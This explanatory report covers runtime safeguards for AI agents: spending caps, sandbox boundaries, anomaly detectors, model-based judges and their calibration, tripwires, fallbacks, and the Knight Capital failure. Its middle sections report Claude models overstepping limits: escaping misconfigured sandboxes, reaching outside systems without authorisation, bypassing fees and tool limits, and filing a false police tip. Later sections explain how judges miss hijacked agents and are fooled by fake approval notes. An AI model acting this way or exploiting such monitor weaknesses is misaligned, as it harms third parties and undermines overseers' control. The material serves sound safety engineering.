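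A rate limit gives people time to react, though it doesn't reduce the total. At one payment every ten minutes, 40 payments take about six and a half hours rather than a few seconds. Limits on time and computation mainly stop a stuck agent, as in the retry loops behind some of the budget overruns that Khan collected. They protect poorly against a quick mistake, since one wrong payment uses almost no time or computing power. When a run reaches a cap, the gate can refuse the one action or halt the whole run, but halting raises other problems.

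### Analysing caps in advance

The combined effect of several caps can be hard to predict. Software can work it out before the job starts if the rules meet Ray's conditions that counters only go up and are compared only with fixed numbers. A rule may add the new amount to the counter before comparing, as the payment cap does.

The per-recipient cap uses what Ray calls keyed counters, with a separate counter for each key. Here the key is a recipient and a day. Each action must have one key, and the rule may read and update only the counters for that key. A fixed set of overall counters, such as the day's spending on all recipients, can run alongside them.

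The proof reduces infinitely many possibilities to a finite number. Once a total has passed its cap, the exact amount doesn't affect any later decision, so the software can treat all totals above the cap as the same value. Every recipient is subject to the same rule and no recipient's total affects another's, so analyzing one recipient covers them all. The analysis needs memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the rules, but it may still take a long time. Checking a payment during the run is quick, even with many thousands of recipients.

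For example, suppose the company adds a limit of two payments per recipient per day to its caps of $5,000 per payment and $10,000 per day. Two payments of at most $5,000 cannot total more than $10,000, so the daily cap becomes redundant. Software could detect this before the run, but it could not determine that $10,000 is too much or that an approved account belongs to a fraudster.

This guarantee doesn't cover some natural changes to the rules. If refunds reduce the running total, the counter can go down. The company can avoid this by counting payments and refunds separately and capping each. A rolling 24-hour total would solve the midnight problem, but it must also subtract old payments as they expire. A rule that one supplier may never receive more than another has the same problem, because it depends on the gap between two counters, which can grow or shrink even if both counters only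 go up. A gate can still enforce all these rules one payment at a time, but the company can no longer be sure that software can always analyse them beforehand.

### When the boundary was missing

*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published by the AI company Anthropic in August 2026, reported on automated searches through the records of recent internal evaluations of its Claude models. In the evaluations that ran inside the company's sandbox tooling, the searches found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. They did find mistakes in the sandbox settings that models had made use of, without compromising any outside system. Anthropic also introduced a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

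Wrong settings had more serious results in four incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four occurred in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. The false description may have made matters worse by giving Claude a reason to take real systems for simulated ones. A plan reviewer who believed it could have approved an attack on those systems.

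Anthropic's initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of these incidents but missed a batch of transcripts. The company found the fourth incident, which dated from January 2026, only in August, while gathering records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further cases of similar severity. The wider search is reassuring, but the earlier miss is a reason to be cautious about any finding that a model stayed inside its sandbox, since that finding depends partly on how well the records were searched.

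In another evaluation, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately left the boundary open, giving Claude Mythos 5 internet access while asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The testers had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

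On October 9, Anthropic disclosed further cases on real websites, including some run by federal, state and local government agencies in the United States, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind an access control or a fee, and got around limits in their own web-fetching tool. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping.

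On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it came to one about an unsolved murder. It made up a tip and submitted it through a Philadelphia police form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms.

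The police website's records showed the tip marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, according to a TechCrunch report that Bot Mutiny cites. That was 72 days after the submission. The police learned of it on October 7, after 81 days, and called the delay unacceptable. Faster detection would have allowed an earlier warning, but even an alarm within a minute would have come after the tip arrived. A network boundary that let the model read pages but not send data would probably have blocked the submission, even if nobody had anticipated police forms. Such a boundary can still let some actions through, because some websites act on an ordinary page request.

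Anthropic afterwards chose a much blunter boundary. It cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). As a result, the company has had to move some public evaluations offline and stop running others. Anthropic also built tooling that blocked all the disclosed cases in tests, though this is weak evidence that it would block new ones.

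Cutting off the evaluations doesn't cover Claude's everyday work inside the company. In one of the October cases, a researcher was using Claude Mythos 5 for a statistics project, and the model queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic is moving the work of internal agents like this one to centrally managed infrastructure with strong containment.

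## Anomaly detectors and model-based judges

Suppose the agent emails a supplier on Wednesday to ask for new bank details. The agent is allowed to send email, the supplier is on the approved list and the message costs nothing, so no permission or cap stops it. An exact rule is hard to write because many questions to suppliers are legitimate. Checks for this kind of harm usually produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for an alarm. A stricter threshold catches more harm but blocks more ordinary work.

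### Unusual sequences of actions

A statistical detector compares a run's record of tool calls with those of past runs. The record may include the order of the calls, their arguments and the length of the replies. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained a network to compress a sequence of steps and rebuild it. If the network rebuilds a sequence badly, the sequence probably differs from those in its training data. The network also learned to recognise whether the steps suit the task. One check takes 32 milliseconds, fast enough to run at every step. The verifier in *TrajAD* (2026) also works during the run, halting the agent before its next step when it finds an anomaly.

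*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors on finished agent runs. An agent is hijacked when instructions planted in a web page or other source redirect it to an attacker's goal. One detector scored each run using the number of calls to each tool and ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as the length of the run and the share of calls that change something. Runs that resembled the hijacked ones in its training data scored higher. Abbasi and colleagues set the threshold to flag 80% of those hijacked training runs.

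Such a threshold can fail when the agent gets new tools. When the experimenters hid every tool name at test time, the share of non-hijacked runs that the detector flagged rose from 19% to 66%. For a second detector, which read the calls in order, the share rose from 4.5% to 74%. That detector had an input for "unknown tool", but no training run had used it, so its effect on the score was arbitrary. Hiding a fifth of the tool names during training largely fixed the problem, keeping the false-alarm rate between 5% and 7%.

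Five detectors trained on synthetic runs also failed on a different benchmark, where they did no better than guessing on recorded runs. One of the five was nearly perfect when trained on that benchmark instead, but it had mostly learned to recognize wording. In the synthetic data, for example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the benign training runs and only 5% of the hijacked ones. A company that buys a detector trained on other people's agents therefore has to test it on its own agents.

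### Why most alarms are false

Harmful steps are rare, so even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 step in 10,000 is harmful, and that a detector catches 95% of harmful steps and flags 1% of harmless ones. A million steps include 100 harmful ones, of which the detector catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless steps. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%,

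or fewer than 1 in 100. In general, if a share π of steps is harmful, the detector catches a share d of them and it flags a share f of the harmless ones, the share of real alarms is πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

If a detector raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless steps, about 87% of harmless 200-step plans trigger at least one alarm (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). This assumes that false alarms at different steps are independent. If they cluster, for instance because the detector flags every payment in a foreign currency, fewer plans trigger alarms but some trigger many.

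Catching more of the harmful steps hardly raises the share of alarms that are real. Even if a detector caught every harmful step, only 1% of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise that share to 8.7%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about detectors of computer break-ins. Axelsson imagined a site that logs a million records a day, 20 of them produced by intruders. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught every intrusion could flag no more than 1 in 100,000 harmless records. Axelsson expected that a security officer who received mostly false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms.

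Tests of agent detectors often hide this problem because they contain so many attacks. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. Their own tool-counting detector scores a randomly chosen hijacked run above a randomly chosen non-hijacked one 88% of the time, which is a good result on a common measure. But if 20 runs in 1,000 were hijacked, it would flag about 15 of them along with 188 non-hijacked runs. The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of harmless work. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary runs and 39% of the benchmark's "hard negatives", which are non-hijacked runs that are difficult to tell from attacks.

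Alarms are more useful when the fault is common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined false successes, runs in which an agent reports success without completing the task. The threshold depended on the time available for human review, so people check only the 10% of runs with the highest scores. At this threshold, a light statistical detector found 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. These figures imply that about 7% of all runs were false successes, far more than 1 in 10,000. The strongest model-based judge found only 13% of the false successes, hardly more than the 10% that reviewers would find by picking runs at random.

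### Predicting a bad state

A predictive monitor estimates the chance that a run will reach a bad state later. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one tested on simulated household robots and self-driving cars. The monitor checks a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen, or the robot has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state, and experts mark some states as unsafe.

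ProbGuard first counts how often one state follows another in recorded runs. In one example, the robot turned on the stove in 31 of 184 transitions from the state "stove off, robot in kitchen", so that transition gets a probability of about 17%. ProbGuard can also add one to the count of every possible transition, so that those missing from the records don't get a probability of zero. The chance of staying safe from a state s is then

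safe(s) = Σ P(s → s′) × safe(s′),

summed over all possible next states s′, with a value of 0 for unsafe states and 1 for a safe finish.

In the supplier job, suppose that when the bank fails to reply, the agent checks the payment's status 80% of the time and pays again 20% of the time, and that half of those second payments are duplicates. If nothing else can go wrong, the chance of staying safe is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A monitor that intervenes when this chance falls below 0.95 would act as soon as the bank failed to reply, before any second payment, while one with a threshold of 0.85 would wait.

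The user chooses the threshold and the response. ProbGuard can stop the run or add a warning to the agent's prompt. In the household tests, with an agent using GPT-4o-mini, the results were:

| Response | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
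| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented harm mainly by keeping runs from completing their tasks, as at least 87% of runs were neither unsafe nor successful. Warnings preserved most of the completed tasks but left more than five times as many unsafe runs as stopping runs at the same threshold did.

In the driving tests, ProbGuard's false alarm rate on safe drives was 0% at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. It warned before the violation in all seven dangerous scenarios, but at 0.3 the warning sometimes left almost no time to react. In two scenarios, it came 0.34 and 0.01 seconds ahead, compared with 24 and 15 seconds at 0.7.

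The probabilities are rough, because Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used only 30 recorded runs for each scenario or task. By their own analysis, the driving tests need between 185 and 1,016 runs to give an estimate within 0.1 of the model's true value with 95% confidence. The method also assumes that the future depends only on the current state, so it can't distinguish a third payment time-out from the first unless the state records how many have occurred.

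### Judges that read the action

A model-based judge, usually a language model, reads a proposed action and can apply a policy written in ordinary language, such as "don't share confidential information". It may return a number, which the developer compares with a threshold, or a yes or no.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a widely used judge. In auto mode, the judge replaces the user's approval of each risky command from Claude Code, a programming agent. The judge sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the judge into approving something, and removes the tools' replies because they may contain planted instructions. As a result, the judge can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

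Instructions take the place of a numerical threshold. In the first stage, the judge answers yes or no without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the action before deciding. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls and misses on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

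| Judge | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The 17% is about nine actions, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwriting the project's history. Even a false alarm rate of 0.4% would interrupt 55% of harmless 200-step plans if every step went to the judge, but in Claude Code many steps skip the judge, including file reads and edits within the project.

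People did much worse than the judge at the same job in an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Each of 1,053 paid testers received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the judge blocked 89%. The judge let through 110 of the 910 commands that testers approved (12%) and 6 of the 143 that they refused (4%). The commands that people missed were thus harder for the judge too, but it still caught 88% of them, perhaps because many testers were approving by habit. The result may not carry over to flaws that a careful reader of a plan overlooks. Claude Code users seem to take plans more seriously than single actions, rejecting 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of the requests to approve a single action.

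Judges can also carry over to new settings better than trained detectors. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published judge prompt that they did not train on either benchmark. On the recorded runs where the trained detectors did no better than chance, it ranked a hijacked run above a harmless one 93% of the time. Its developer, Meta, had evaluated the prompt on the same benchmark, so the figure may be inflated. Even with this result, if 2% of runs were hijacked, fewer than 10% of its alarms would be real.

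### The limit on trading misses for false alarms

A better judge can reduce both kinds of error, up to a limit set by what it can see. Suppose a judge sees only the wording of an email, which comes in three kinds:

| Wording | Share of harmful emails | Share of harmless emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 60% | 1% | 60 |
| Slightly odd | 30% | 9% | 3.3 |
| Routine | 10% | 90% | 0.11 |

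Blocking only the alarming emails misses 40% of the harmful ones and blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Blocking the odd emails as well reduces misses to 10% but raises false alarms to 10%. The judge can get rates in between by blocking the alarming emails and a random half of the odd ones, which gives 25% misses and 5.5% false alarms.

No rule that uses only the wording can have a false alarm rate below 5.5% at a 25% miss rate. Blocking any group of emails stops some harmful ones and some harmless ones, so the best rule starts with the group that has the highest ratio of harmful to harmless emails and works down until it has caught enough harmful ones. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the general result in 1933, and Ray applies it to judges of agent actions.

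A second judge that reads the same wording can't beat this limit. Harmful and harmless emails within the "slightly odd" group look identical to both judges, so combining their votes can't separate the harmful emails from the harmless ones. A second judge can still help if the first uses the wording badly. In one of Ray's tests, averaging three judges raised the chance of ranking a harmful item above a harmless one from 0.814, for the best single judge, to 0.839, though Ray did not test whether this gain could be due to chance. Such gains shrink when the judges make the same errors.

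New information can raise the limit on a judge's accuracy. Ray showed judges 123 pairs in which the action and the text were identical, but the instruction came from the user in one case and from a tool's reply in the other. A judge that saw only the action would have to guess. With the source included, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version the higher risk score in 116 of the 123 pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in only 15 and gave both versions the same score in the rest, so a judge must also be able to use the information. Anthropic reduced its judge's miss rate on a set of artificial attacks from 12% to 7%, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. But adding the agent's messages and the tools' replies made the same judge worse at spotting actions that went too far.

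Ray tested current judges by having 23 models score 132 short instructions, 97 of them ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals. A model's chance of ranking an attack above an ordinary task ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. After correction for the number of comparisons, no model was detectably better than Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model that scored 0.81. Larger models did not consistently do better. The test was too small to settle the ranking, since it could typically detect only differences of about 0.10 or more. The judges also saw no history of the run, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

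### What a calibration certificate promises

Conformal calibration chooses a threshold with a guarantee about misses. The developer collects n examples of harmful actions, has the judge score each one and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a target miss rate δ, the threshold is the score in position k, where k is (n + 1)δ rounded down. The gate blocks every action that scores at least this high.

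If the next harmful action comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 positions among theirs. The gate misses the action only if its score falls in one of the lowest k positions. The probability of this is at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than δ. This bound holds for any judge, however poor. It applies to the miss rate averaged over possible sets of examples and future harmful actions, so a particular threshold or type of harm may have a higher miss rate.

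The certificate does not cover false alarms. When k is 0, the only threshold that meets the target blocks everything. With 17 examples and a 5% target, (17 + 1) × 0.05 = 0.9, which rounds down to k = 0. The gate needs at least 19 examples before it can allow anything at that target.

Ray's test used half of its 35 attacks to set the threshold and the rest to check it, so when the target was to miss at most 5% of attacks, all 23 judges blocked every action. At a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks. At 20%, it missed 13.8% of the attacks, but the uncertainty range reached 26.4%, so the test did not confirm that it met the target.

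Long plans need far more examples. To keep the chance of any miss in a 200-step plan below 5%, this method divides the 5% by 200, giving a target of 0.025% for each step, which takes at least 3,999 harmful examples. Calibrating on whole runs avoids this division, but the recorded runs must then be representative of future runs.

The guarantee also fails if future harm looks different from the examples. Ray altered the 35 attacks by adding a short note that claimed an administrator's approval. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven judges tested.

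### How blocking changes the run

When a gate blocks an action, the agent usually continues and may try something else. In Ray's experiment, a gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge blocked 78% of calls and cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 episodes. A gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge and a higher threshold blocked 12% of calls and cut successful attacks to 30, a drop that could be due to chance. The stricter gate also reduced the share of office tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%, with no benefit there because no attack succeeded in those tasks even without a gate.

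Ray then repeated 389 episodes and compared each one with its ungated counterpart. For the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 only with it. For the lighter gate, the counts were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking sometimes diverts an agent into an attack it would otherwise have avoided. Some of these cases may be ordinary variation between runs, because the same 389 episodes, run twice without a gate, produced 45 successful attacks the first time and 38 the second.

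Records of unmonitored runs can't show how an agent will react to a block, because they contain no blocks. Ray proves this with two imaginary agents that each propose two actions. For example, each agent's first action might be harmful 10% of the time, and its second always harmless if the gate allows the first. Their unmonitored records would then look exactly alike. But after a block, agent A's second action might always be harmless, while agent B's is harmful half the time.

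Suppose also that the judge gives every action the same score, so the gate can prevent all harm only by blocking every action that might be harmful. For agent A, it needs to block only the first action, which stops an average of 0.9 harmless actions per run. For agent B, it must block both actions, which stops an average of 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 harmless actions per run. The company can't learn which agent it has from unmonitored data, however much it collects. It has to run the agent with blocking switched on, preferably in a test environment.

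A gate can respond better if it keeps a record of what it has blocked. In another two-step example, Ray calculated the best possible gates that let harm through in at most 5% of runs. A gate with full memory blocked an average of 0.55 harmless actions per run. One that used only the current score and step number blocked 0.86, and one with a fixed threshold blocked 1.14. Claude Code uses a simple form of memory. When it blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and lets the agent try a safer way, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and hands the decision to the user.

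## Tripwires, halting and safe fallback

A halt protects people only if it leaves the system in a safe state, meaning one it can stay in without causing harm. Claude Code can halt after three blocks in a row because a programming job can usually wait for the user, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway is still in danger.

### From the alarm to the restart

In the supplier job, a tripwire compares each supplier's bank account number in the new database with the number in the old one. Suppose that it runs after the 60 copying steps and before the first payment. An alarm then goes through five stages:

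1. The trigger is a mismatch. One account number ends in 4471 in the old database and in 4417 in the new one.
2. A fixed rule decides what happens next: any mismatch halts the run. The agent has no vote, because its explanation of the mismatch could be part of the fault.
3. The monitor stops the run. It cancels the agent's access to the bank and both databases, clears the queue of scheduled payments and ends any helper agents.
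4. The job is now in a safe state. No money has moved and staff can still work from the old database, so the problem can wait until morning.
5. Before a restart, the finance manager finds out why the number changed, has the other 1,799 records checked for the same fault and approves a new run. The agent can't give this approval.

A weakness at any stage can make the other stages ineffective. If the trigger only sends an email, the halt depends on somebody reading it. If the monitor ends the agent's program but leaves its scheduled payments in the queue, the money still goes out.

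In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described tripwires as automatic tests that shut an AI system down at signs of danger. They could monitor the system's behaviour, its abilities or the content of its reasoning. One of his examples was a network socket that appears to lead to the internet but triggers a shutdown. Bostrom warned that a tripwire achieves nothing if the developers simply switch the system back on, or change it just enough to avoid triggering the tripwire again. He saw tripwires mainly as temporary protection during development and doubted that they could contain a superintelligent system, which might find a way around them.

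Current agents are far from the systems Bostrom had in mind, but they do sometimes work around restrictions, as Claude models did on real websites. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on September 14, 2026, tries to prevent this through the model's own behaviour. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the code would forbid the company's in-house models from resisting correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people. Users and operators could not override this rule, and any AI system that a model delegates work to would also have to obey shutdown instructions. According to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), the models would have to treat any breach of the code as a failure, so an agent could not count a task as a success if it broke a rule to finish it. Microsoft opened the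 draft to six weeks of public consultation and plans to use a revised version to guide model development from 2027.

A rule telling the model to stop can't replace a stop enforced from outside, because training may not make the model follow the rule every time. Cancelling the agent's access works whether or not the model cooperates. Cooperation is still useful because a cooperative agent can tell staff which steps are half finished and pass the shutdown on to helper agents that the monitor doesn't know about.

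### Four responses to an alarm

A full halt is only one possible response, and often not the best one:

| Response | Effect on the run | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one action | The agent carries on without it | The rest of the job doesn't depend on that action | The agent finds another harmful route, as sometimes happened in Ray's experiment |
| Ask a person | The run pauses | Waiting is harmless and the person has enough information to decide | The answer comes too late, or the person approves out of habit |
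| Halt for good | The run ends, and only a new approval can start another | The system is safe when idle | The work stays half finished |
| Hand over to a simpler backup | The work continues, usually less well | Something has to keep operating | The backup takes over too late to recover |

SafeGate's monitor halts the robot permanently after any violation. This design is simple to build and test, but halting can leave a danger in place, as when a robot stops while holding hot coffee over a child.

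Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that when a monitor raises an alarm about a component, the other systems ignore that component's output. The alarm therefore turns a malfunction into a loss of function, which some larger system has to make up for. At the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, either of two protection systems can put the reactor into a safe state by tripping it. The plant then produces no electricity, but other power stations can. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state, because it has to keep flying until it lands.

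### Handing over while the backup can still recover

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a standard design for such cases, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the system, a simple and well-tested controller stands by, and a decision module monitors the system's state and chooses between them. Sha later gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose main flight controller has a backup that uses the older, proven control laws of the Boeing 747.

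The decision module uses two sets of states. S is the set of acceptable states, such as "the car has not hit anything". R is the smaller set of states from which the backup can keep the system in S from then on. The module lets the complex controller continue only if the system will still be in R at the next check, whatever the complex controller does in the meantime. Otherwise it switches to the backup at once, because by the time the system is about to leave S, the backup may be unable to keep it there.

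For example, suppose that a self-driving car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The backup does nothing but brake, at 5 m/s², and 0.5 seconds pass between the trigger and the start of braking. For speed v, delay t and deceleration a, the distance the car needs is

d = vt + v²/(2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 m.

The trigger distance must therefore be at least 50 m. If the monitor waits until the obstacle is 45 m away, the car is still in S, because it has hit nothing yet, but it has already left R. It has only 35 m left when the brakes engage, and it hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h.

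The calculation also shows how the required distance changes with the monitor's design and the road. A monitor that takes ten readings a second needs another 2 m, because the car covers that distance between readings. If a remote operator has to approve the braking and the total delay is 5 seconds, the distance grows to 140 m. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, the car needs 90 m even with the short delay. A trigger fixed at 90 m would work on both wet and dry roads, but on dry roads the car would brake for many obstacles that the main controller was about to steer around.

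By this standard, some of ProbGuard's warnings in the driving tests came too late, because a car with a half-second delay would not have begun to brake before the violation.

Aircraft engineers call this approach runtime assurance. In 2017, ASTM International published a standard, initially for drones, that describes how a simple monitor and recovery function can keep a complex function within safe limits. The US Air Force has used a related system on F-16 fighters since 2014. It continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if the system rolled it upright and pulled up, and compares that path with a map of the terrain. It takes control only when the escape path is about to come too close to the ground, and gives control back to the pilot afterwards. An earlier trigger would add a margin of safety but would interrupt pilots who are flying low on purpose.

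Returning control to the complex controller requires a separate rule. If it resumes at the same boundary where it lost control, the two controllers may switch back and forth. Designers can avoid this by letting the complex controller resume only when the system is well inside R or a person approves.

A shield applies the same idea to single actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018) for agents that learn by trial and error. Their software works out in advance which states are recoverable. It starts with all acceptable states and repeatedly removes any state in which every available action might lead out of the set, until no more can be removed. In every remaining state, the agent has at least one action that keeps it in the set no matter how its surroundings behave, and the shield allows only such actions.

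Suppose a robot uses one or two units of charge per move and must always be able to get back to its charger. At n moves from the charger, it needs at least 2n units. If it has 11 units and is four moves away, one more move outward could leave it with 9 units at five moves away, where it needs 10. The shield blocks that move, and the robot has to turn back. With 12 units, the shield would allow the move. The robot's learned program keeps control throughout, whereas in Simplex the backup takes over completely.

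Both designs need a model of how the system can behave, and any error in the model carries over into R. A research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) addresses this weakness. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposes a "gatekeeper", an AI system that keeps an autonomous agent within agreed safety limits. It would rely on a mathematical model of the agent's surroundings and on evidence, ideally a proof, that the chance of serious harm in that model is low enough. While the agent runs, software would check whether incoming data still fits the model, especially the assumptions behind the proof. A proof about a power grid might assume that demand never rises by more than a certain amount in a minute. A faster rise would set off an alarm even if the grid was still working normally.

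Dalrymple's plan also includes a backup policy that the system switches to when it can't verify the main one. The backup would perform worse but meet the safety requirements in a wider range of situations. Shields would also speed up the main policy's training, since the agent would never explore actions that the verifier rejects.

Ammann's new version of *Safeguarded AI*, written in May 2026, explains that ARIA has since cancelled the programme's machine-learning strand, which was to train these policies, and moved its £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann keeps runtime monitoring as defence in depth. A main controller with a monitor and a backup remains a possible application, but the initial focus is cybersecurity. Both versions are research plans,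 so they describe how a fallback for AI systems might work but don't show that it does.

### Work that has no safe halfway point

An engineer can use physics to work out when a car can still stop, but whether office work can be halted safely depends on how somebody has arranged the job. Suppose that each supplier switches to the new database as soon as its batch arrives, and a tripwire halts the agent after 37 of the 60 batches. The new database now holds the current details of 1,110 suppliers, and the old one holds those of the other 690. Staff who open either database see an incomplete or outdated list. If a colleague corrects a bank account number in the new database, a payment program that still reads the old one will send money to the wrong account. The half-finished migration can cause harm even though the agent has stopped, because the rest of the company keeps working.

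The simplest remedy is to create a safe state in advance. The company can keep using the old database until the agent has copied all the records and the checks have passed, then switch every supplier over in one step. It can abandon the copying at any point before the switch. Databases also offer transactions, which make a group of changes take effect completely or not at all. With one transaction per batch, a failure can't leave 12 of the 30 records missing. A single transaction for the whole migration would be safer, but it might prevent staff from changing supplier records for hours.

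A checkpoint is a saved copy of a state to which the job can return. It works only if the saved state was sound. With the typical delays that Wang, Wen and colleagues found in failed runs, a fault in a 200-step plan would enter at about step 36 and show up only at about step 170. A checkpoint from step 160 would contain the fault, so the company also needs to keep one from before step 36. However, going back that far also erases correct changes that others have made since.

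Where the job can't simply restore an earlier state, it can take a compensating action, a new step that reverses the effect of an old one. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this method for databases in *Sagas* (1987). They split a long job into short steps and gave each step a compensating action. If the job fails partway, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. Some steps are much easier to reverse than others:

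| Step | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a batch of records | Delete the copies | Nothing, if nobody has edited them |
| Switch the payment program to the new database | Switch it back | Corrections that staff entered only in the new database |
| Email a supplier | Send a correction | The supplier may have acted on the first message |
| Pay an invoice | Ask for the money back | The recipient may refuse |

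The order of the plan's steps therefore matters. All 60 copying steps come before the 140 payments, so the company can return to where it started until the agent makes the first payment. That payment corresponds to the 50 m mark in the car example, and the comparison of account numbers should run before it. If the agent alternated between copying and paying, the company would almost immediately lose the ability to return fully.

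After a halt cuts off the agent's access, something else has to run the compensating actions. An ordinary program with its own narrow permissions can do this, much like the simple controller in Simplex. The program may also crash, so staff should be able to rerun it safely. Repeating some actions, such as deleting the same copies, does no harm, but requesting the same refund twice might.

### Knight Capital: alarms without a stop

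On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost control of a program that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

In the days before, Knight had installed new code on the program's eight servers. A technician missed one of them, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and had not retested the function. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so when the market opened, the eighth server ran the old function and began to send orders without registering that it had filled them.

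In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion short, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

Between about 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails could have warned Knight of the problem, but it had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Another part of the order system registered that the customers' orders were complete but didn't pass this on to the program that was sending new orders.

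The unwanted trades went into an account with a position limit of $2 million. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed that limit in about a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Its main risk monitor relied entirely on people watching it. It didn't display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening, but the account mixed trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell which source was responsible. At the same pace, an automatic stop after ten seconds would have held the positions to about $25 million. Knight would still have had to sell them, probably at some loss, since a halt doesn't undo completed trades.

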